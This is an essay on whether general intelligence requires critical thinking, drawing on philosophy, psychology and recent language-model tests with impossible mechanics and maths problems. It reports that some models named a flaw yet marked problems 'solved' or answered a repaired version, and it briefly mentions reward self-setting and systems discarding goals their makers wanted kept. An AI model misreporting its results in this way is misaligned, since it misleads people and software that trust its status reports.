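# Does General Intelligence Require Human-Style Critical Thinking?

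## What critical thinking is, and what the question asks

Critical thinking means questioning claims, premises and one's own reasoning, and being ready to revise beliefs according to the strength of the evidence. General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. For more than a century, philosophers and psychologists have doubted the common assumption that anyone who solves hard problems well will also spot bad questions and catch mistakes in their own reasoning. Language models, the text-writing programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given this doubt practical importance, because researchers can now give the same system a hard problem and a subtly impossible one and compare the results.

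In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) did this with 14 models and 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution, and the other differs in a single figure or assumption that makes the situation physically impossible. In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that can push up against it but cannot pull it down. Two loads press on the beam, the heavier one towards the right, which makes the left end rise by 3.49 millimetres. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows the left end moving down by 2.84 millimetres. The prompt contained no warning that a problem might be flawed, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

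Anthropic's model Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation that the left end had stayed on the bed, gave numbers for a beam in full contact, and marked the problem solved. It solved 13 of 25 valid problems in a separate set from the same families but rejected only 3 of the 30 flawed ones, so its weakness was not only in calculation.

### From reflective thinking to a consensus definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* traces the term, as the name of an educational goal, to the American philosopher John Dewey, who more often called it reflective thinking. In *How We Think*, Dewey (1910) defined it as the "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief or supposed knowledge, including the reasons for holding it and what follows from it. In his simplest example, a man out walking feels the air turn cool and thinks of rain. Accepting the thought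 at once would be "uncritical thinking". He begins to reflect when he looks up for a dark cloud, because he is then looking for facts that could confirm or refute the thought.

Dewey held that reflection of this kind starts from perplexity, as when a traveller reaches a fork in an unfamiliar road, and that nothing prompts it while activity runs smoothly. A flawed question that reads smoothly causes no such perplexity, so it doesn't prompt reflection. The traveller's purpose also guides the inquiry, since someone who wants the most beautiful path will test the alternatives differently from someone who wants the way to a particular city. In these passages, Dewey takes the purpose as given.

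Dewey wrote that "natural intelligence is no barrier to the propagation of error". His example was the hunter who reads tracks expertly but believes absurd stories about how animals came by their habits. Believing these stories does not make him worse at hunting. Later research on people supports Dewey. *Critical Thinking* (2021), a review in the *Journal of Intelligence*, reports that a high IQ does not protect against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

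The most widely used definition of critical thinking came eighty years after Dewey. Facione (1990), in *Critical Thinking*, reports the conclusions of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers. He consulted them by the Delphi method, in which a director circulates the panel's answers anonymously over several rounds and the experts reconsider their views in light of each other's objections. They defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment which results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation, and inference", along with an explanation of the considerations behind the judgment. Explanation and self-regulation count as skills too, which makes six core skills in all. More than 95 per cent of the panel regarded analysis, evaluation and inference as central, and about 87 per cent said the same of interpretation, explanation and self-regulation.

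Sonnet 5's failure on the beam falls under evaluation, which in the panel's account includes finding out whether an argument relies on false or doubtful presuppositions. This can be called premise-checking, which means noticing that a question is ill-posed, lacks information or rests on something false. Self-regulation covers examining and correcting one's own reasoning. One panellist remarked that it seems to be on a different level from the other skills, because people exercise it by applying those skills to their own thinking. Psychologists call monitoring and steering one's own thinking metacognition, which includes knowing what one can and cannot do. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures, gave each a probability of between 50 and 99 per cent that it would settle it, and then spent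 about three weeks trying. If these estimates of its own ability were accurate, the model would succeed on roughly seven in ten of the conjectures it had rated at 70 per cent. Five of the entries turned out to contain no definite true-or-false claim to settle, although the model had given each of them at least even odds.

Reflection, in the broad sense needed to compare people with machines, means assessing one's own beliefs, reasoning steps or goals. Goals are an important addition to Dewey's definition.

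The panel disagreed about whether the meaning of "critical thinking" includes dispositions, which are tendencies to use an ability unprompted. The experts' list of dispositions included inquisitiveness, honesty about one's own biases and willingness to reconsider, and 83 per cent agreed that these mark the good critical thinker. A smaller majority, 61 per cent, would include them in the term's meaning, arguing that someone who has the skills but habitually leaves them unused is not a critical thinker. Another 30 per cent wanted the term to cover only the skills, so that a lazy reasoner or a sophist would still count.

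The majority's usage is more helpful here because skill and disposition can differ greatly. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with planted contradictions. In one, a library holds 50 books, of which half are in English, 10 per cent in German and the rest in Spanish, but the question then gives the German share as 20 per cent and asks for the number of Spanish books. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out 4 per cent of the flaws in such questions without being asked to look for them and 74 per cent when the prompt told it to check, so it had most of the skill but hardly any of the disposition. Newer models do better than o4-mini, which dates from 2025, but asking twice, with and without the hint, remains the clearest way to separate skill from disposition.

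### One ability or many?

People show a comparable gap. American Educator's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* (2020), a column by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, describes an experiment in which subjects had to work out how to destroy a tumour with a ray that also damages healthy tissue. Some had just read a story with the same structure, about an attack on a fortress, but still failed. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, nearly everyone found the answer.

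Such results are one reason some authors doubt that critical thinking is a single general ability. Willingham had already argued in *Critical Thinking* (2007) that thinking processes are tied to knowledge of the subject. For example, a student can learn that they should look at an issue from several perspectives but lack the facts to do it. In a later column, he adds that neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly and that school programmes in general critical thinking have produced little transfer to new tasks. Kagan, in *Is Critical Thinking a General Talent?*, argues that it is not. Someone who knows nothing about optics and sees a pencil in a glass of water, for example, has compelling evidence that water bends pencils.

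Possin, in *Critical Thinking and the Unbearable Lightness of Karl Friston's Active Inference Framework*, calls this view "grossly mistaken". He argues that counting is always counting something, yet nobody concludes that eggs and planets need different arithmetics. Likewise, he says, a good reason in any field needs premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Possin concedes that meeting these standards often takes expertise, which brings the two sides closer than their tone suggests. They still disagree about whether trained skills carry over to new fields. Willingham thinks the data favour the view that critical thinking is a collection of specific skills, but says the matter is uncertain.

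The flawed questions above fit this middle position. The standard that a problem's data must be consistent is universal, but the knowledge needed to spot a violation varies. The beam problem takes a good deal of mechanics, while the library question takes only careful reading. A system's record on one kind of flaw is therefore weak evidence about its record on another.

### Four activities on one beam

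Much of the confusion about machines and critical thinking comes from running together four activities that the beam problem allows one to tell apart.

*Working through many steps.* Solving the valid version requires finding how much of the beam has lifted off the bed, which in the correct solution is the leftmost 2.15 metres. That length depends on the forces under the beam, and those forces depend in turn on how much of the beam still touches the bed. Long working like this can look like reflection, but a fixed procedure can produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists deriving a conclusion by an algorithm as an example of what is not critical thinking.

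*Detecting errors in the steps.* A wrong sign or a mistake in the units will make the result wrong. Yang and Wang checked their own answer keys by solving every problem with two independent methods and keeping it only if the numerical answers agreed to one part in a million. Checks like this are valuable, but they can fail to test the question itself. A solver who has accepted the gauge reading may recheck every line and find the arithmetic correct.

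*Questioning the premise* here means doubting the gauge reading itself. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra replied that the beam should rise by about 3.49 millimetres, that this contradicts the gauge, and that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also stated the contradiction, but then set the reading aside, solved the corrected problem and reported the original one as "solved". Three recent models failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems put to them, and in 11 of those 12 replies the model likewise named the flaw but answered a repaired version. An engineer who reads the whole reply would learn that something is wrong, but software that reads only the status field would miss it.

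*Questioning the goal* would mean asking whether the calculation is worth doing at all, for instance whether the structure should exist or whether the engineer's purpose deserves help. A system may question every figure it receives without doing this, and the experiment doesn't test for it. Even GPT-6-Astra's refusal stayed within the task, since the prompt allowed "cannot solve" as an answer.

### Four questions in place of one

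The last distinction calls for a second notion of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to any given goal. Dewey's traveller uses it to find the road to the city, but not to judge whether the city is worth the trip. It does give the traveller a reason to doubt the map, because a false map leads to the wrong place. Instrumental intelligence therefore supports checking premises only where a false premise would spoil the result. Yang and Wang mention that their models may fail for a related reason, since scoring that counts only correct answers rewards a model for answering rather than abstaining.

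The title question divides into four questions, and an answer to one does not imply an answer to the others.

**Is critical thinking part of what intelligence means?** The Delphi panel grouped it with problem-solving, decision making and creative thinking as higher forms of thinking, and said that nobody had yet satisfactorily examined how they overlap. The review *Critical Thinking* discusses a proposal to treat it as the model of intelligence for real-world problems. The answer depends on how intelligence is defined, so the better evidence is the definitions and tests that researchers actually use. It would count against including critical thinking if a system could meet those definitions and pass those tests, handling a wide range of unfamiliar problems, without ever assessing any of its own beliefs or steps. An argument that no such system is possible, because unfamiliar problems always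 require a system to correct itself, would support including it.

**Does it grow automatically with ability?** If so, solving and questioning should rise together across people or systems, even without training aimed at questioning. The evidence from Yang and Wang's 14 models is mixed. Ranking the models by valid problems solved gives a fairly similar order to ranking them by flawed problems rejected, with a correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean identical rankings). Yet GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) found a similar spread in *BrokenMath*, which asked 2025 models to prove competition theorems that had been altered to make them false. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of the original problems, just under half, but DeepSeek-V3.1 went along with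 70 per cent of the false versions and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37 per cent.

Large differences in critical thinking between equally able models are the best evidence that it doesn't grow automatically with ability. A correlation between the two is weaker evidence for automatic growth than it seems, since a developer may have trained the newer model to flag bad questions. A single score can also mislead, because results vary between runs. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs of Yang and Wang's test, and 12 in a fourth.

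**Can other processes replace critical thinking?** The obvious candidate is an outside checker: a test, program, proof checker or person that finds errors in the answers a system proposes. Good results from an unreflective system with such a checker would suggest that they can. Tasks for which nobody can build a checker, or in which the checker inherits the system's false premise, would be evidence against this. Even a small change to the answer form can matter. When Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 12 under the ordinary form. Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30, but its correct solutions to the valid versions of the problems fell from 24 to 19. One may object that the new form merely moves the critical thinking to the people who designed it. The same is true of many outside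 checkers, and it leaves open how much of the questioning the system itself has to do.

**Does an AI need critical thinking to be useful or dangerous?** Usefulness is easier to test. A system doesn't need critical thinking to be useful if people get reliable work from it while doing the questioning themselves, but it does if the work fails as soon as they stop reading closely. For danger, the answer depends on which part of critical thinking is meant. If serious harm requires long plans that fail unless the system catches its own mistakes, then a system must be able to detect its errors to be dangerous. Incidents in which a system did damage by pursuing an assigned task without ever examining the task would show that a system can be dangerous without questioning its goals.

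More critical thinking does not by definition mean more safety. Most of the Delphi panel refused to include ethics in the concept, and only 17 per cent held that a lawyer who uses the skills to get a guilty client acquitted should not be called a critical thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Robert Ennis, one of the field's main theorists, thought an education in critical thinking without concern for the worth of every person would be "deficient and perhaps dangerous". A system that examines its goals might discard a harmful one, or a harmless one that its makers wanted it to keep.

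## Early theories: does intelligence require self-criticism? 1960 to 2012

The idea that solving unfamiliar problems requires correcting one's own mistakes owes most to the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper asked how people get from particular observations to general theories. Observations can disprove a general theory but never prove it. However many white swans people have seen, the next swan could be black, which would disprove the theory that all swans are white. Popper argued that theories start as guesses, which he called conjectures, and that knowledge grows because people try to refute these guesses and provisionally keep the ones that survive.

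In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper extended this pattern to all living things. An organism faces a problem, tries a tentative solution, eliminates errors and then faces a new problem. He wrote that an amoeba and Einstein both work by trial and error, but that Einstein deliberately searched for his own errors to learn from them. A scientist can also write a theory down, and if the theory is wrong, it can be discarded without the scientist dying.

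Nearly everyone who considered the question after Popper agreed that a problem-solver needs some process that removes errors. They disagreed about whether the problem-solver has to find the errors itself, by reflecting on its own guesses, or whether death, reward, colleagues or instruments can remove them instead.

### Critics inside the mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence, proposed that parts of the mind detect problems in its own thinking. He calls these parts Critics in *The Critic-Selector Model of Mind*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006). No single method solves every kind of problem, he argues, so a mind needs to notice when its current method is failing and choose another. Each Critic recognises one type of trouble and activates a "Way to Think" that may suit it. For example, if a problem seems unfamiliar, the mind tries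 describing it differently. If the problem seems too complex, the mind replaces it with a simpler one, and if nothing else works, the person asks someone else for help.

In the solvable version of the beam problem, for example, a solver could begin with the simple assumption that the whole beam rests on the bed. The equations would then require the bed to pull the left end down, which it cannot do. A Critic that recognises impossible forces would stop the calculation and switch to a method that assumes part of the beam lifts off.

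Minsky considers simple policies for when several Critics respond at once, such as obeying the one with the highest priority or the most specific advice, but expects them to fail in complicated situations. He therefore adds higher-level Critics that supervise the others. When too many Critics respond, a higher-level one calls for a more detailed description of the problem, and after a series of failures it switches to a different set of Critics. Some Critics work after the fact, for instance by recognising that an action had a bad and irreversible side effect.

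This is a good argument that a general problem-solver needs some form of metacognition, but a weaker argument that it needs critical thinking. Minsky writes that people begin to reflect on their thinking mainly "when some trouble comes", so his model has the same gap as Dewey's account. A false premise that reads smoothly activates no Critic unless the mind has one for that kind of falsehood. Each Critic can also be a simple if-then rule, so a mind could have many Critics and do very little that resembles reflection. Minsky was also proposing a design, and he did not try to show that every other design would fail.

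### Deutsch's argument from explanation

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, made a stronger claim in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with the full range of human cognitive abilities, must create explanations, and that it can do this only by conjecture and criticism. By an explanation he means an account of why something is so, for example that apples fall because space-time is curved. Deutsch (2019) added part of the reasoning in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*.

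1. A general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. AGI is therefore possible.
2. A program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not be an AGI.
3. The ability that sets people apart from apes and from all existing programs is the creation of new explanations.
4. A mind cannot copy an explanation from outside or derive it from observations. It has to guess.
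5. Most guesses are wrong at first, because there are more ways of being wrong than of being right. A mind that guesses therefore needs a way to correct its guesses.
6. The correction is itself creative work, and the mind has to do it for itself.
7. An AGI must therefore criticise its own conjectures.

The claim about imitating brains shows only that AGI can exist. The argument depends largely on the definition in the second premise. Under that definition, a machine that outperformed people at almost everything but never created an explanation would not count as generally intelligent. Anyone who defines general intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve needs a further reason to think that explanations are indispensable. Deutsch gave one in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 interview for a software company's podcast. He agreed with his interviewer that someone who understands the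 explanation of a behaviour can extrapolate from only a few examples of it. This makes explanation a very efficient way to deal with new cases, though it doesn't rule out other ways.

The argument also depends on a broad sense of "criticism". Deutsch thinks people learn each other's behaviour, including language, by creative conjecture and creative criticism. On this view, a two-year-old who works out what "tomorrow" means has made guesses and rejected some of them. That may well be right, but the child isn't thinking critically in the sense of Facione's panel. It is easy to believe that intelligence requires criticism if the word covers every unnoticed rejection of a bad guess, but then the claim implies little about reflection. The need to correct guesses isn't enough to prove the much stronger claim that intelligence requires deliberately assessing one's own beliefs.

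The argument also doesn't show that an intelligent being will habitually question things. Deutsch told Sana that early humans could wonder whether there was a better way to build a campfire, but very rarely did. He believes that creativity evolved to help people absorb what others in their group already knew. On his account, then, people had the ability for hundreds of thousands of years but were hardly disposed to use it to improve things.

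Deutsch's 2012 essay extends the argument to goals, which goes well beyond the need to correct guesses. He objects to programs whose thinking is "constitutionally incapable of violating predetermined constraints", because such a design would remove the creativity that makes an intelligent being a person.

Deutsch rejects a rival account of learning, Bayesian updating, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis and raises or lowers it as evidence comes in. According to Deutsch, this can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but it cannot produce new ones. A commenter in *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the internet forum LessWrong, suspected that the conflict between the two schools is a "paper tiger". The two accounts are compatible if updating evaluates guesses and some other process produces them. A commenter in the same discussion proposed that this other process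 must be some form of search, which past experience can make more efficient but cannot replace. A psychologist had worked out a theory of this kind half a century earlier.

### Selection without a critic

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, described how errors can disappear without anyone criticising them. In "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960), he argued that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent process for selecting among them, and a way to preserve and reproduce the ones selected. In biological evolution, mutation, survival and inheritance play these roles. Birds with badly shaped wings leave fewer offspring, so the flaw becomes rarer even though nobody has identified it.

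Campbell called a variation "blind" if being correct made it no more likely to occur. Human guesses don't seem blind in this sense, since people rarely guess at random. A doctor looking at a rash considers a handful of diseases and ignores thousands. Campbell answered that whatever narrows the guesses is itself knowledge produced by earlier rounds of variation and selection. He explained eyesight the same way. An animal that sees a rock does not have to bump into it, but the eye evolved through a long process of trial and error.

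Campbell thought the same thing happens in the mind. He drew on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described a sleepless night in which ideas rose in crowds and collided until pairs of them locked together. Poincaré did not consciously weigh each combination, and he believed that most never reached awareness. Computer programs that generate many candidate solutions and keep the highest-scoring ones also follow Campbell's method.

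Selection of this kind doesn't check whether its test is a good one, a weakness that matters for critical thinking. It keeps whatever passes, including errors the test doesn't detect. In the impossible beam problem, a process that kept the answer closest to the gauge reading would settle on a wrong answer and keep it. Another round of selection could replace the test, but that round would need a test of its own. In nature the final test is survival, which is slow and wasteful.

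### Skill without deliberation

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that intelligent behaviour needs much reasoning. His paper "Intelligence without Reason" (1991) describes robots made of layers of simple behaviours, with no central part that plans or keeps a full model of the world. One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans. The part that found cans steered the robot until it stood in front of one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started to reach when they stopped turning. Herbert did not need an internal record of the can, because its sensors would show whether one was there.

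Herbert kept adjusting to its surroundings without ever representing a mistake as a mistake, which is evidence that coping with a changing environment does not require self-criticism. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, since Herbert could do little besides collect cans. Brooks argued elsewhere that reasoning would turn out to be fairly simple once machines could perceive and act well, because perception and movement had taken far longer to evolve. His robots of that period were too limited to test this claim.

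The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found a similar lack of deliberation in human experts. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart traced the path from the novice, who follows rules, to the expert, who immediately sees what a situation calls for. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums left him little attention for analysing the positions.

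A few games by one player are weak evidence. Kaplan also had years of lost games and their analysis behind him, so he may have done much of the criticism earlier. The brothers accepted that when the stakes are high and there is time, experts deliberate and reflect critically on their own intuitions. This leaves the narrower claim that experts can act well without reflecting at the moment of action. That claim becomes less plausible the less a situation resembles those they have practised, so it is weakest for the unfamiliar problems that define general intelligence.

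### Crossing a river in four ways

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged several of these ideas in a sequence in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He imagined four kinds of creature that differ in how they test possible actions. Suppose each has to cross a river that is deep where the surface is smooth and shallow at the one place where it ripples.

*Darwinian creatures* inherit fixed behaviour. Some tend to enter smooth water, and others tend to enter where the water ripples. Those that enter smooth water drown, so after many generations nearly all the survivors' descendants cross at the ripples. No individual has learned anything. If a flood moves the shallow place and the ripples no longer mark it, the species can adapt only through more deaths.

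*Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learn from reward. One of them tries wading across at several places, gets swept back to the bank twice, and finally reaches the berries on the other side by crossing at the ripples. The berries make it more likely to cross there again. It has learned within its lifetime, but only because none of its early mistakes killed it.

*Popperian creatures* can test an action in an inner model of the world before taking it. Such a creature, having seen a branch sink out of sight in the smooth part of the river, predicts that it would sink there too and stays on the bank. It can discard a bad plan without being killed by it, much as Popper said we can let our theories die in our place. This protection depends on how accurate the model is. If the model wrongly represents smooth water as shallow, stepping in will pass the inner test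 and the creature will drown.

*Gregorian creatures* are named after Richard Gregory, a British psychologist who held that a well-made tool gives intelligence to its user. They think with tools that others have made, and words are among the most important. A Gregorian creature can probe the river bed with a pole, read a depth marker, or ask someone who crossed yesterday. If there is a bridge, the creature can cross without thinking about the water, because engineers have already considered whether the bridge will hold.

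Each kind of creature suffers less from its errors than the one before. Testing moves from the environment into the head with the Popperian creature, then partly back out to poles, maps and other people with the Gregorian one. Dennett also counted many animals besides humans as Popperian, so testing actions in advance cannot be enough for critical thinking. Language lets people go further and ask whether the map was drawn before the flood. But they can use a map without asking this, and if the map is good, they usually get across.

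### Does the criticism have to be one's own?

These cases cast doubt on Deutsch's claim that a mind has to correct its guesses for itself. Popper provides some of the best evidence against it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that agree with the findings of real scientists. Popper denied that this would fully be science, because Crusoe has nobody but himself to check his results and correct his prejudices. He thought the objectivity of science comes from scientists criticising each other and doesn't require each of them to be impartial, so a stubborn theorist with sharp colleagues can contribute as much as a modest one.

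Deutsch accepts that an animal's competence can come from corrections the animal did not make itself. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him about a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle without having seen another cat do it. Patel thought this looked like a conjecture followed by an experiment. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a vast amount of knowledge, in the form of a program that turns new inputs into suitable behaviour. The same program would make another animal do the same thing in the same circumstances, so he denied that the cat is creative at all. He thinks an animal that could tell a story would be creative, because telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

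Deutsch's reply concedes that evolution, working entirely outside the animal's mind, can equip the animal for surroundings it has never met. He denies that this is the human kind of generality, and he has a better argument for this than the bare claim that guesses need correcting. An outside test has to exist before it can eliminate anything, and new explanations often need new criticisms that someone has to invent. An attempt to cross the river succeeds or fails without anyone devising a test, but a new explanation of gravity goes untested until someone thinks of an observation that would count against it.

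The critic need not be the person who made the guess, though. One physicist can propose a theory and another can think of the experiment that refutes it. In mathematics, a program can do the checking. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof checker Lean certified some of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, although humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Deutsch could respond that a certificate shows that a theorem is true without explaining why. Even so, his argument establishes only that the process of inquiry as a whole must include criticism, not that every mind taking part must supply its own.

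Keeping some criticism close to the guessing is still practical because it can greatly reduce the number of attempts. Suppose that a solution takes 20 steps with ten options at each step, and that only one sequence is right. If an outside checker judges only complete solutions, a blind guesser may need to submit as many as 10<sup>20</sup> of them. If each wrong step is rejected immediately, 200 attempts are enough. These numbers are the same whether the guesser or a colleague rejects the wrong steps. But colleagues and instruments are seldom available at every step, and without them a mind that can detect its own errors has an enormous advantage. This argument from efficiency supports error detection more than it supports questioning premises or goals.

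### Goertzel's reply, and Deutsch on today's AI

In the 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. He considered it plausible that a single idea was missing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, replied that year in "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". Goertzel agreed that AGI is possible but did not think it needed one great philosophical discovery. He blamed weak hardware, a lack of funding and the difficulty of integrating many different components into a working whole, as he thought the brain does.

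Goertzel's reply addresses Deutsch's diagnosis more than his premises, since a system of many components might well include some that propose ideas and others that criticise them. On the diagnosis, later events favour Goertzel, at least about hardware and money. Deutsch had compared trying to build a machine that turns "experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas" to treating infections by balancing the humours. Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of text and then with rewards, and these models now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Goertzel's point about integration has held up less well, because the progress came largely from making one type of neural network much bigger.

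Deutsch hasn't changed his mind about what is missing. He told Sana that language models are very useful and let him write perhaps twice as fast, but that their direction of development is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. To explain the difference, he contrasted adding 357 to 753, which he called mindless because the objective is well defined, with gardening, in which people keep forming new conjectures about what the garden should be as they work. When the interviewer asked what would be a sign of AGI, he said it would be a book or paper with a theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. He returned to the subject in July 2026, in a discussion entitled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

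Deutsch has nevertheless accepted a test that a machine could pass. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain its thinking would be an AGI. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The model would also have to explain why it had picked that problem, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Deutsch's reason was that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning given motivations into actions.

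This is in tension with his statement that the sign of AGI would be a theory and not a machine. The two are easier to reconcile if he would be convinced by the model's account of why it chose the problem, rather than by the physics. Physicists could check a theory of quantum gravity without knowing how the model found it, but checking the theory would not show that the model had considered other problems and judged this one worth solving.

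## Formal definitions of intelligence and the cost of thinking, 1991 to 2019

Some mathematical definitions measure intelligence only by its results. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized what they had in common as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula. If critical thinking is part of what intelligence means, it should appear in such a formula, or at least be necessary for a high score.

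### Scoring an agent by its results

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's "universal intelligence" is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
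- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
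- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments in E.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

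Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations scores higher, because this method gets some reward in many environments. A program that looks two rewards ahead does better still. For example, it will climb a playground slide to get the reward for sliding down, while a program that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom and collects a small reward for resting.

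Legg and Hutter's definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so it cannot require reflection. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one examines all its beliefs and the other examines none. Critical thinking therefore counts only to the extent that it improves performance. Legg and Hutter say much the same about understanding. If it improves performance anywhere, the score already includes the benefit, and if it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care about it.

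In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, and anyone who says no loses it. After twelve rounds the intelligent answer is plainly yes, but in round 13 the man shoots whoever says yes. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given the evidence. Their formula gives less weight to games that take a longer program to describe, and a hidden twist makes the program longer. If the twist adds ten bits, the game counts about a thousandth as much. An agent that doubts a rule that has always held will therefore tend to score lower, unless something in the evidence prompts the doubt.

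That result depends on the weights, which are open to dispute. In discussing the formula, the 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also vary somewhat with the programming language used to measure complexity.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that could have produced its history, weighs each by its simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It revises its beliefs perfectly in response to evidence, which is part of critical thinking, but it never checks its own reasoning because it never reasons incorrectly. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the scores exactly, although Legg and Veness (2011)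 tried to turn the definition into a workable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Real agents have a reason to check themselves because their limited time and memory lead them to make mistakes.

AIXI doesn't evaluate its goal either. Legg and Hutter place the reward in the environment, outside the agent's control, because an agent free to set its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Intelligence as they define it is purely instrumental, and later arguments about the risks of AI also rely on this notion.

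### A table with every answer

The philosopher Ned Block attacked the idea of judging intelligence by behaviour long before this formula existed. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) criticises the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Block imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps basing those replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine repeats the process with conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues this way.

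Such a machine would hold a sensible conversation on any subject, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It could also look like an excellent critical thinker. If the judge typed the impossible beam problem, the machine could reply that the gauge reading contradicts the loads, but only if a programmer had spotted the contradiction years before. The programmer would have done the real questioning. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

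*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. Legg and Hutter accept the example but deny that it matters whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. In their framework, the agent chooses among a finite number of actions and receives a finite number of signals, so a large enough table could reproduce any agent's behaviour, reflective or not, for any fixed number of turns.

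No one could build the table, however. Block himself estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He adds that a smaller vocabulary and various tricks would shrink the table, but would only postpone the explosion in its size.

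The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the whole task of intelligence was to avert explosions of this kind. Following them, one could define intelligence as sensible behaviour that does not depend on an exploding search. Block answers that this definition supports his position, since it includes the internal process. He also sees a dilemma in it, because some version of his table may qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings may not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

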